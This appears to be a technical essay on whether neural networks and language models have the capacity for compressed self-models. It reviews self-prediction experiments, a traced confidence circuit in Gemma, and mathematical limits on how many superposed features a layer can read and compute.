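In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar and colleagues tested whether networks become simpler when they have to predict themselves. They trained ordinary classifiers to do two things at once: name the class of an input, and output the activations of one or more of their own layers. Training minimised a joint loss:

loss = task weight × classification error + self-prediction weight × average squared error of the predicted activations

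Both the predictions and the activations they have to match depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

| Task | Network | Self-prediction weights | Effect on task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1 to 50 | Little change, except in the two smallest networks |
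| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an extra hidden layer | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | Word embeddings and a small hidden layer | 100 and 500 | Slight improvement |

Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the final layer and by the real log canonical threshold. The spread matters because a network with many weights near zero leaves much of its input unused. The threshold estimates a network's effective number of parameters from how the loss changes near the trained solution. Both measures fell on all three tasks, and the threshold fell further as self-prediction counted for more, except in a few MNIST networks where training had broken down.

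Those breakdowns are the most direct evidence that self-prediction can compete with a network's main task for capacity. The MNIST networks with 64 and 128 hidden units became poor at recognising digits when the self-prediction weight was 20 or 50, but those with 256 and 512 units did not. The predictions had their own output units, so the two tasks were competing for the hidden layer.

Part of the explanation could be that the loss averages over the activations, which puts more pressure on each unit in a small network. But this cannot fully explain the result, because a weight of 20 across 128 units (0.16 per unit) caused a breakdown, while a weight of 50 across 256 units (0.20 per unit) did not. The result supports the view that width is a limit, although the task was unusually demanding. These networks had to predict every unit in the layer, while a compressed self-model would cover only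 a few selected facts.

The experiment does not show that a self-model can fit within a fixed width. A digit classifier with 64 hidden units normally has ten outputs, one per digit, but this one needed 74 to include its self-predictions. Premakumar and colleagues removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity, to compare networks of the same structure. They measured the effect of self-prediction on the rest of the network.

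It is also unclear whether self-modelling caused the simplification. In a forum post about the work, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers acknowledge that a network could predict its activations perfectly by copying them to the output. They report that the prediction weights moved towards an exact copy but never reached it. A commenter pointed out that the network could also always predict zero, while training shrinks the activations until that prediction is nearly right. This would be an indirect form of activation regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large activations, with no real self-model involved. The researchers replied that their loss also depends on how the activations vary together, but agreed to run a direct comparison.

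If the effect is real, the network would have fewer and more regular internal states, so fewer of them would have to share each self-description. But a language model's basic training task, predicting the next token, does not directly reward predictable activations.

### What later self-modelling experiments found

Some of this work comes from attention schema theory, which proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained image classifiers that also had to predict their own attention, meaning which parts of the image most influenced the result. They then trained a second network, the receiver, to tell the first network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

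| | Receiver also trained to predict its own attention | Receiver not trained to do so |
|---|---|---|
| First network predicts its own attention | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| First network does not | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Networks that predicted their own attention were much easier for other networks to read, and somewhat better at reading others. Pairs of them did better at colouring in a picture together without overlapping, with an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs of ordinary networks. Networks that predicted their own attention were no better than ordinary ones at classifying images.

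These results fit the idea that self-modelling makes a network more regular, but sparser attention might also explain them. Only the self-predicting networks had a component that switched off some of their attention, and Farrell and colleagues used the resulting sparser patterns in the test. Those patterns might have been easier to recognise even without self-prediction.

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tests compression more explicitly. Xie built a small agent that had to find food and avoid predators, with an internal state of 96 numbers. Its self-model compressed these to 16 numbers and used those 16 to predict all 96 five steps ahead. Other modules estimated the agent's confidence and how surprising its own state was.

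When Xie supplied the modules' outputs to the agent as optional extra inputs, the agent ignored them. The confidence estimate hardly varied, and changing it made almost no difference to the agent's choices. Xie then rebuilt the agent so that its decisions had to depend on these signals. In a changing environment, the rebuilt agent ate 1.08 food per death, up from 0.90. But an agent without self-monitoring scored 1.03, and one that had a slightly wider network instead scored 1.18. None of these differences was statistically significant.

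A small self-model can therefore still add nothing. Xie suggests that the agent did not use the signals because they were a delayed and less detailed version of information it already had. A compressed self-model helps a network only if it reduces computation or is available somewhere the original information is not.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, a 2026 study of networks that disable their own components, found that a very short self-description was often sufficient. The synthetic network had 24 components, which form 276 pairs. A simple rule predicted the damage from disabling a pair by adding the damage from disabling each component alone, so it needed only 24 measurements. When the network had to choose the least harmful pair to disable, the rule scored 0.006 in ordinary cases, on a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 is the worst.

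The rule did badly when two components backed each other up, because disabling either one alone did little harm. It scored 0.33 on choices involving these pairs (lower is better), while a self-model trained on 56 pairs as well as the single components scored 0.01. The learned self-model was worse in ordinary cases, at 0.21, and neither method could handle components that worked only in combination. Which summary is best therefore depends on the decisions it has to support. The learned self-model was also a statistical program outside the network, so it used none of the network's width.

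### One vector for every token

The other argument for a compressed self-model relies on attention and does not require the network to become simpler. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes attention as effectively unrestricted across positions, since each layer can read the stored representations of every earlier token.

In the running example, ten active self-facts account for about 150 of the 800 bits at one position. The total grows with the length of the text:

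| Token positions | Self-facts stored, ten per position | Bits about the network itself | Bits available in one position's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 150 | 800 |
| 50 | 500 | 7,500 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 800 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 15 million | 800 |

Fifty tokens, about a short paragraph, could store a rich self-model of 500 facts. The last column does not change, because a longer text gives the network more vectors but not wider ones.

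The totals in the table are upper limits for this example because they assume that every position stores different facts. Neighbouring positions will often repeat the same ones, such as how confident the model is. Much of a self-model spread across a text will also describe the network's earlier states, because a transformer does not revise a token's state after processing it. If the model was uncertain about an answer at one position, that position will still represent the uncertainty after the model has checked the answer. To correct this, the model has to store a new fact at a later position and read that instead.

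### Following one self-fact through a language model

Researchers have traced one self-fact along this route. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question together with the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. The signal took this path:

1. The model processes the tokens of its answer.
2. At the line break just after the answer, attention in layers 22 to 28 gathers information from the answer tokens. The state there comes to represent how good the answer is.
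3. The model reads the rest of the prompt, which ends in a colon where it must give its confidence.
4. At the colon, attention in layers 30 to 36 retrieves the confidence signal from the line break.
5. The final layer turns the state at the colon into a confidence rating.

To find this path, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular positions. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the model's ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked an unimportant position. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the 10% control. The model was evidently not computing its confidence from scratch when asked.

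They also moved the state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence on a high-confidence question, even though that question and its answer stayed the same. The state therefore carried confidence itself, not just the content of the answer. It also explained 38% of the variation in the model's ratings, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer tokens together explained 10%.

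The model reduces an evaluation of its answer to a small signal, stores that signal before any request for a rating, and retrieves it later from a different position. This is close to what a compressed self-model would need to do. Similar experiments supported the same account in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small.

This is probably not the only path, since most ratings stayed the same when Kumaran and colleagues blocked it. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link between the colon and the line break had no effect. They suspect that the signal then travelled through some of the more than one hundred tokens in between. If so, several positions held the same self-fact, which makes it more reliable but uses storage that could have held other facts.

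### Where the width still applies

Everything the colon retrieves has to go into the colon's own residual stream. An attention head does this with a weighted sum:

what a head adds to the reader = sum over the positions it reads of (attention weight) × (information taken from that position)

An attention head's weights add up to 1. Suppose ten earlier positions each hold ten different self-facts, and one head copies all of them with equal weight. The position it writes to receives 100 self-facts, each at a tenth of its original strength, in a vector from which simple linear readouts can reliably pick out only about 40 active features. Many facts that were readable at their original positions would no longer be readable after the head combined them.

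However, a head can learn to extract only the confidence signal from each position. A network can also retrieve facts in stages, using some at one layer and clearing them before it retrieves others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints of components freeing up space in the residual stream, which suggests that this is possible. The limit therefore applies to how many facts are needed at once, and a decision such as whether to decline a question may need only one or two.

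There is also a proven limit on how much a reader can take in. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers function composition, where a network has to look up an item in one table and then look up the result in another. For example, a model might look up which answer it was least sure of, and then which source that answer came from. If each table has *n* entries, a single attention layer cannot solve every such problem when:

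number of heads × (width + 1) × bits per number < *n* × log₂ *n*

The proof is a counting argument. There are *n*ⁿ possible first tables, so a message that identifies one exactly needs *n* × log₂ *n* bits. If the message is shorter, at least two tables must produce the same message, so the reader will give the wrong answer for some inputs.

For a network of width 4,096 with 32 heads and 16 bits per number, the left side is about 2.1 million bits. The theorem therefore applies only to tables with more than about 124,000 entries. A table linking 10,000 self-facts to one another needs about 133,000 bits, so the theorem does not rule it out. Interference between active features limits the reader much sooner.

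Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to perform as many sequential lookups as it has layers. One extra layer makes the task exponentially easier. Depth can therefore matter more than width for a self-model that requires several steps of reasoning, although the proof covers how the requirements grow, not their size in a particular model.

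### What written reasoning adds

Layers also restrict where a model can use a stored self-fact, because attention can carry information only to layers above the one that produced it. Gemma's confidence signal forms at the line break in layers 22 to 28, so layer 10 cannot read it, even at a later position.

The model can get around this by writing. Each word it produces goes back in at the first layer, where every layer can use it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out how narrow this route is. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Even at that rate, the running example would need:

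- about 9 tokens to write down ten self-facts with their strengths
- about 48 tokens to write down the whole sparse state
- nearly 1,000 tokens to write down a dense state at 4 bits per dimension

A 2024 forum post proposed writing a model's whole state into the context. This would be slow, especially in ordinary prose, since much of it is predictable and carries less information per token. The part of its state that a model can put into words also has limited capacity. But a compressed self-model could fit in a sentence or two.

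Writing can also make up for a lack of depth. Chen and colleagues prove that some tasks become exponentially easier when a transformer can write out intermediate steps. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers* cites a related experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) on questions that require two facts in sequence. Models sometimes retrieved the first fact too late for the remaining layers to retrieve the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. Writing out the first fact similarly makes it available to the earlier layers, provided that the model writes the correct fact.

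How much a compressed self-model can do depends on whether the network has computed the right summary. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two ways for information to reach the last token. The model can retrieve particular earlier tokens exactly, or it can use summaries computed at earlier positions. A one-bit summary of each section is enough for the last position to determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, but finding the token at an arbitrary place in the string requires retrieving that exact token, which attention can do.

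A model can answer questions about itself either from a summary it has already computed or by retrieving states from earlier positions. Its confidence in an answer is a summary, which Gemma computes without being prompted to. To recall whether it was unsure at a certain sentence, a model could retrieve the state from that position. Finding which two of forty statements rest on the same doubtful source would be much harder if no earlier position had recorded the connection. There are 780 possible pairs, and the relevant facts might be readable at forty separate positions but not all together in one vector. The model could still work through the pairs in writing, a few at a time.

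## How many features can be active and readable at once

A fact about the model itself is useful only if later layers can distinguish it from everything else in the same vector, and each additional active feature makes the others slightly harder to read. The optimistic position therefore depends on many features being readable at once, and the argument that width is a limit depends on that number being small. A compressed self-model needs room for only a few facts alongside the task.

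### How interference adds up

Suppose every feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1), and every feature's direction has length one. A later layer treats a feature as present when the linear readout for that feature exceeds one half. The interference is the sum of the feature's overlaps with every other active feature. The layer misclassifies a feature when this sum pushes the readout above one half for an absent feature or below it for a present one.

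The size of the sum depends on the signs of the overlaps. In the running example of a million features stored along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/64. If 40 features are active and their overlaps with an absent feature are all positive, they add 40/64, or about 0.63, to its reading, and the feature looks present. If the signs are mixed, most of the overlaps cancel, and the sum behaves like a random walk of 40 steps. Its typical size is then √40/64, or about 0.10, which is too small to cause a misreading.

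How many features can be active at once depends on whether the readout has to work for every combination of features or only for most of them.

### When every combination must be readable

Garg and colleagues study the stricter requirement. Each feature gets one fixed linear readout, and every reading must be within a tolerance ε of the true value, whichever *k* features are active. They prove that a width of order k² log *m* is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*) is necessary. Both bounds leave out constant factors that depend on ε.

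The proof that a width of k² log *m* is enough uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then *k* active features can add at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires halving the overlaps. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where *d* is the width, so halving them takes four times the width, which is why *k* is squared.

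In the running example, the largest overlap is about 0.116. Four active features can shift a reading by at most 0.46, but five could shift it by 0.58, which is past the threshold. Random directions therefore guarantee correct readings for every combination of about 4 active features. A more careful arrangement could reduce the largest overlap, but not below the Welch bound of 0.0156, so a guarantee based only on the largest overlap can never cover more than 32 active features at this width.

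The proof that a nearly quadratic width is necessary has to cover every arrangement, including readouts whose weights differ from the directions of their features:

1. Draw up a table with a row for each readout and a column for each feature. Each entry is how strongly that readout responds to that feature. Ideally the diagonal would be all ones and everything else zero.
2. Every reading comes from the same *d* numbers, so the table's rank, which measures how many of its rows are independent, is at most *d*.
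3. A theorem by Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, every large enough group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
4. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that there must then be a great many such pairs. At least one readout must suffer this much interference from 2k different features.
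5. At least *k* of those features push the reading in the same direction. When exactly those *k* are active, the error is larger than ε.

Garg and colleagues do not specify the constants in their lower bound, so it gives no exact number for the running example. Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies when the tolerance is below one half, *m* is large enough and *k* grows no faster than log *m*.

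*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough comparison by setting all the constants to one. With 100 of a million features active, linear readout would then need about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear decoding about 920. A width of 4,096 would therefore be enough for nonlinear decoding but far too small for linear readout.

### Why a bias and an activation function add little

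Toy networks used superposition only when they had a rectifier, so adding a bias and an activation function to each readout might seem to avoid the quadratic requirement.

Garg and colleagues prove that applying an activation function to the readout does not avoid the lower bound, at least when features are either present or absent and the activation function always rises with its input. Such a function preserves the order of its inputs, so if a neuron's output is always higher when its feature is present than when it is absent, its weighted sum must be higher too. A threshold on the weighted sum would therefore work just as well, and the lower bound also covers readouts with thresholds.

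The rectifier does help in ordinary cases. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features, each active with probability *p*, are stored as opposite arrows. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A rectifier raises this to 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 99% when each feature is active 1% of the time.

### When most combinations are enough

A network rarely encounters the worst possible combination of features, since few inputs will activate exactly those that interfere most with some readout. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) therefore calculates how likely errors are for a given set of active features when the feature directions are random.

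Each active feature adds a variance of 1/d to a reading, so *k* of them add k/d. The chance of a large error falls exponentially with its size. Adding up the chances for all *m* readouts gives:

chance of any error larger than ε ≤ 2m × exp(−dε²/2k)

Keeping this chance below δ requires a width of:

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

The required width now grows in proportion to *k*, not k². With a threshold of one half, ε is 1/2 and the width is 8k × ln(2m/δ). In the running example, a 5% chance of error allows 29 active features.

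This bound is cautious. The simpler rule d ≈ 8k ln *m* gives 4,096 / (8 × 13.8), or about **37 active features**. It guarantees nothing by itself, but treating the interference as a bell curve shows that it is a reasonable estimate:

| Active features | Expected wrong readings among a million |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.001 |
| 37 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 18 |
| 100 | about 690 |

With 37 active features, roughly one state in 14 contains an error, but with 100, there would be several times as many false features as real ones. Vompa checked the bell-curve approximation on smaller cases, with up to 24 active features out of 4,096 and 40,000 random trials per setting. The approximation became more accurate as errors became rarer.

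Three of the assumptions matter particularly for a self-model:

- **All active features are equally strong.** If a self-fact is half as strong as the task features around it, the threshold has to drop to one quarter. Only about 9 features could then be active, so a weakly represented self-fact is easily lost.
- **Every stored feature must be read correctly.** A layer that only needs to read 500 self-facts has far fewer chances to make a mistake. Replacing ln *m* with ln 500 allows about 82 active features, most of which could belong to the task.
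- **The directions are random.** Training can give related features similar directions so that they reinforce each other. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which help each other in familiar text but could make "Christmas in July" harder to represent. In the same way, a model whose features for being unsure and for guessing overlap might misread a state in which it is unsure but not guessing.

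### Finding all the active features together

A linear readout looks for one feature at a time and treats the others as noise. A better decoder would look for a short list of active features that together account for the whole state. This is the approach of compressed sensing, the mathematical study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements.

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of feature values produce the same state, but it may be that only one of them is sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that two different lists with *k* active features each can differ in at most 2*k* places. If no combination of 2*k* or fewer directions cancels to zero, two such lists can't produce the same state. The three arrows at 120 degrees fail this condition for *k* = 2, because all three together cancel.

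From all the lists that reproduce the state exactly, the standard method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This favours lists with few active features, and a computer can find it efficiently. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves that, with random directions, a width of order k log(*m*/*k*) is enough to recover every sparse list exactly. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) reviews evidence that recovery from noisy measurements probably requires a width of at least this order.

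For random directions, the constants are also known. Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, prove that a width just above 2k ln *m* + k is enough to recover a given sparse list with high probability. They cite a slightly better bound of 2k ln(*m*/*k*) + 5k/4. *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010) describes the leading factor of 2 as optimal.

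Without the smaller 5k/4 term, the rule is d ≈ 2k ln(*m*/*k*). In the running example, this gives a limit of about **245 active features**, which need 2 × 245 × ln(1,000,000/245), or about 4,070 dimensions. Including the smaller term lowers the limit to 227. Noise lowers it further, to about 148 under the threshold in *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011).

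| What the decoder must do | Rule | Active features at *d* = 4,096, *m* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Read every combination correctly, with one linear readout per feature | k × largest overlap below 1/2 | about 4 |
| Read most random combinations correctly, with one linear readout per feature | d ≈ 8k ln *m* | about 37 |
| Recover a typical combination by an ideal search, without noise | d ≈ 2k ln(*m*/*k*) | about 245 |

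All three limits assume that a state is a sparse sum of fixed directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested this assumption with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. If the underlying features are real, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same ones. About 70% of the features found by an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 directions also appeared in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 directions.

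This supports the assumption, but Peng and colleagues studied models that turn whole texts into single vectors for search and comparison. The residual stream of a model that generates text could be organised differently.

### Whether a network can decode this way

A single feed-forward layer can only compute weighted sums followed by a bias and an activation function, so the figure of about 37 is the best guide to what it can read. Several layers together could read more by repeatedly reading the strongest feature and subtracting its contribution.

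The three arrows show how this works. When A is at 1 and B is at 0.4, a single readout followed by a rectifier returns 0.8 for A and misses B completely. Suppose the decoder instead subtracts 0.8 of A from the state. The reading of B from what remains is 0.3, so the decoder subtracts that too and starts again with A:

| Round | Estimate of A | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.375 |
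| 3 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| True value | 1 | 0.4 |

A transformer's structure suits iterative decoding because each layer can read the residual stream and add a correction to it. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can do this general kind of decoding, but describes the connection to how real language models work as speculative.

Vompa also compared decoders on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, an open language model. Each decoder reconstructed the activations from up to 32 features, and the model then continued from the reconstruction. A single-step decoder raised the model's prediction error by 0.100, while 32 rounds of subtracting the strongest remaining feature raised it by 0.041. Repeated subtraction evidently preserved information that the model uses and that the single step missed. However, another iterative method did worse than the single step after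 16 rounds, raising the error by 0.132. The test used decoders outside the model, so it does not show that the model's own layers decode in rounds.

An iterative decoder also needs accurate feature directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested decoders on new combinations of familiar features, such as A with C after training on A with B and B with C. An iterative search that used the true directions recovered the features almost perfectly. The same search failed with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of them were substantially wrong. A network has an advantage over an outside observer because training adjusts the layers that write a feature together with those that read it, but this does not guarantee that the network will learn a good decoder.

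### What a whole network can recover from one vector

Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, which packed long texts into one input vector, give a practical measure of how much many layers can decode. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width as the running example, recovered about 4,900 bits from a single vector. With 16 possible strengths per feature, a single layer of linear readouts could be expected to recover about 740 bits from 37 active features, and the sparse code would carry about 4,270 bits at its ideal limit of 245 active features. The whole network therefore recovered more than six times the first amount and slightly more than the second.

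The model can do this even when the text is unpredictable. It could reproduce 792 tokens of random words from one vector, and texts published after its training were no harder than old books. Tarasov and colleagues removed layers from models and found that they recovered less text with fewer layers. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 97 tokens perfectly with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all its layers.

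The amount of information does not translate directly into a number of features. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for the same text could be nearly perpendicular. If the model read the text as a sum of fixed feature directions, the vectors should have been similar. These results show that a network can decode a dense vector, but not that it can read 245 superposed features.

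The model also recovered the text one token at a time, over more than a thousand positions, reading the vector again at each. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct previous tokens. When Tarasov and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B generate 1,568 tokens without this help, its average accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 40%, because one early mistake could make everything after it wrong. A network could similarly unpack a dense self-model over many positions, but this would not make all the facts in it available for a single decision.

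Decoding also interfered with the model's other tasks. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the packed vector in the first few layers, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal, but it could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking attention to the vector in the later layers, which attended to it most, had little effect on accuracy or reproduction. The early processing that unpacked the text therefore also disrupted the task.

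### What this leaves for a self-model

Under the 37-feature limit, a network of this width could keep about ten self-facts active alongside its task. It could even store them in separate dimensions, so the task never interferes with them. Keeping ten of 10,000 facts active would take about 8 × 10 × ln 10,000 = 737 dimensions, or 18% of the width. The remaining 3,359 dimensions would have room for about 30 active task features.

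Inactive features are informative too, so a self-model with only ten active features could still be rich. If a later layer can reliably read a zero for "this answer contradicts my previous one", the network has accurate information about its state. With ten of 500 features active, later layers could therefore read whether each of 500 statements about the network is true. This is a strong argument for the optimistic position, as long as most of those statements are false at any moment.

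If all 500 had to be active together, the people who think width is a limit would be right. Even an ideal search would need 2 × 500 × ln(1,000,000/500), or about 7,600 dimensions, nearly twice the width available. Adding width would raise the number of readable features only roughly in proportion. At a width of 16,384, which Kuratov and colleagues give for the largest Llama 3 model, linear readouts could recover about 148 active features, four times as many as at 4,096.

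A compressed self-model with a few strong, well-chosen facts avoids most of this problem. It fits well within the 37-feature limit and needs no search, so it can be useful even if it forms near the end of the network. A self-model with more than a few dozen active facts would need several layers to decode it, or would have to spread its facts across positions and use a few at a time.

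## Whether superposed features can be computed with, and how many trained models use

Even if a network can read "I am unsure" and "this is a medical question" from its state, it has to combine them to act on both, for instance by advising the user to see a doctor. The combination is a new feature, which some layer has to compute and write into the residual stream in a form that later layers can read.

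### Joining two features

If each fact is either absent (0) or present (1), one neuron can join them. It adds the two readings, subtracts 1 and applies a rectifier:

unsure AND medical = ReLU(unsure + medical − 1)

The AND of two facts is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Researchers use AND as their main test case because weighted sums alone cannot produce it and because larger logical circuits are built from it.

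Using one neuron per pair is expensive. The million features in the running example form about 500 billion pairs, and even pairing 10,000 self-facts with a million task features gives 10 billion. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that neurons can share the work if few features are active:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires only when at least two features in its subset are active.
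2. To check a particular pair, average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.
3. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise a neuron fires only if other active features in its subset set it off, which is rare in a sparse state, and the averaging dilutes it.

When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed for all the pairs grows roughly as √*m*. Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer with random weights makes every pair readable, so a network doesn't have to learn weights for this.

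These results describe how the number of neurons needed grows, and they leave out large factors. Even in the easier case, where each input feature has its own coordinate, the proof uses a width of order log⁸ *m*. For a million features, that is 1.3 billion neurons if the constants are one. This is far fewer than 500 billion but still too many for a network of width 4,096.

The random-layer result should make us cautious about probes. If almost any layer makes "unsure and medical" readable, finding it with a probe does not show that the model uses it. A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the model *could* use what the probe finds. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be linearly separable even when no feed-forward layer makes their AND linearly separable, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small. Features combine reliably when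 their readings stay close to 0 or 1.

### Error correction between layers

Every AND layer passes on some interference, and over many layers the error can grow exponentially. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each AND layer. It takes in the superposed features and writes out the same features with less interference. For a single feature, two rectifiers are enough to show the idea:

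cleaned reading = ReLU(2 × reading − 0.5) − ReLU(2 × reading − 1.5)

A reading of 0.12 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1. Their layer does something similar for all the features at once, with fewer neurons than features. A network of width *d* that alternates the two kinds of layer can run a very deep logical circuit with about *d*^1.5 features at every step. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

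This is the best answer so far to the worry in the 2024 forum post that errors compound when a network models itself repeatedly. But if an error has crossed the threshold, the correction layer makes it look like a fact.

Correction also erases differences of degree. Applied repeatedly, the formula above turns a confidence of 0.6 into 0.7, then 0.9, then 1, so a model that was slightly sure ends up certain. The proofs cover only yes-or-no features, which Hänni and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters for self-models because confidence, the best-documented self-fact, comes in degrees. A network could store it as several yes-or-no facts, such as "more than 60% sure", but that would require more active features.

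There is some evidence of error correction in a real model. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, barely changed its output. Hänni and colleagues cite this as weak evidence, which seems right, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove an upper limit by counting. Suppose each output of a layer joins one of 10,000 self-facts with one of a million task features. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so specifying an output's pair takes about 33 bits. The weights must contain this information, because nothing else distinguishes layers that compute different sets of pairs.

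A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million weights. It could compute at most about 505,000 chosen pairs at one bit per weight, and about 8 million at 16 bits. In general, a layer of *n* neurons with a fixed number of bits per weight can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. This limit applies even if the layer may be wrong on some inputs.

This limit still applies when a random layer makes every pair readable, because a later layer needs its own weights to read each pair it uses, and those weights count too. Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction between representing all possible outputs and computing the particular ones a task requires.

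Ignoring constants, the results compare with the storage limits as follows:

| | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Features per step in the circuits of Hänni and colleagues (*d*^1.5) | 262,000 | 741,000 |
| Features computed by Adler and Shavit's own construction | 122,000 | 403,000 |
| Adler and Shavit's upper limit (n²/ln *n*) | 2.0 million | 7.4 million |
| Directions that can be stored with overlaps up to 0.12 | 2.5 million | 6.4 trillion |
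| Directions that can be stored with overlaps up to 0.15 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

The top row exceeds the second only because it omits the logarithmic factors that the second includes. Adler and Shavit's construction is the more efficient of the two at large widths.

The number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number one layer can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of the width. The two limits happen to be close at a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.12. At larger widths or looser tolerances, a network can store far more features than one layer can compute. The computation limit applies to each layer separately, and a typical feed-forward block has eight times as many weights as the square layer in the table, so a whole language model could compute many more features than these figures suggest.

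Self-facts may be harder to compute with than most features. In Adler and Shavit's main technique, each output has its own random group of neurons, which receives both of its inputs. This works well if each input contributes to few outputs, at most about 32 when there are a million outputs. A self-fact such as "I am unsure" could contribute to many more, because it could matter for hundreds of topics. Adler and Shavit give each such input a reusable group of neurons, but this creates more background activity, so a layer can handle only a limited number of them.

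Small trained networks do learn to compute in superposition. In an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, networks learned to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features. A separate circuit for each feature would take two neurons, but the trained networks shared neurons between features. Shi and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, caution that the solutions depend on the architecture and the training objective. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found output channels in toy networks after ordinary training.

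### When many features are active

The guarantees in the table assume very few active features. The width that Hänni and colleagues require grows with the square of the number of active features. With ten active, their formula would allow a network of width 4,096 only about 262 features per step, fewer than it has dimensions. Adler and Shavit's requirement grows exponentially with the number active, and ten active features would multiply it by more than 10,000. Neither construction is therefore useful for a self-model with ten active facts.

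Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, get more encouraging results by asking what happens on typical inputs. They consider a layer that reads every possible pair from a state with *k* active features stored along random directions. If each neuron's threshold is halfway between the readings for one and two active features, the required width for large *k* is about:

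d ≈ 4k × (√(2 ln *k*) + √(2 ln *m*))²

For the running example, this gives about 17 active features, compared with about 37 when a layer only reads features one at a time. Raising the thresholds slightly to guard against the more common kind of error increases the 17 to about 24. These figures are rough because the formulas are meant for larger numbers of active features.

Other features in the stream also add interference, even if the layer does not use them. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that a layer needs four times the width if it reads only a quarter of the active features. Suppose ten of 10,000 self-facts are active, and a layer combines them only with one another. By the same formula, a width of 4,096 allows about 25 active features in total, which leaves 15 for the task.

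They also show that average accuracy can be very misleading. In one calculation, 1,024 of about a trillion features were active, and the layer computed an output for each of the 6 × 10²³ pairs of features. On average 427 outputs were wrong, an error rate of 7 in 10²², yet at least one output was wrong on 85% of inputs. The error rate is so low because almost all pairs contain no active feature and are easy to get right.

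The opposite happened in another setting, where all 4,096 simulated inputs came out without errors but the expected number of errors per input was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Errors are correlated because all the pairs that include a feature depend on the same reading of it. Rare inputs dominate the average, because one badly wrong reading makes an enormous number of pairs go wrong together.

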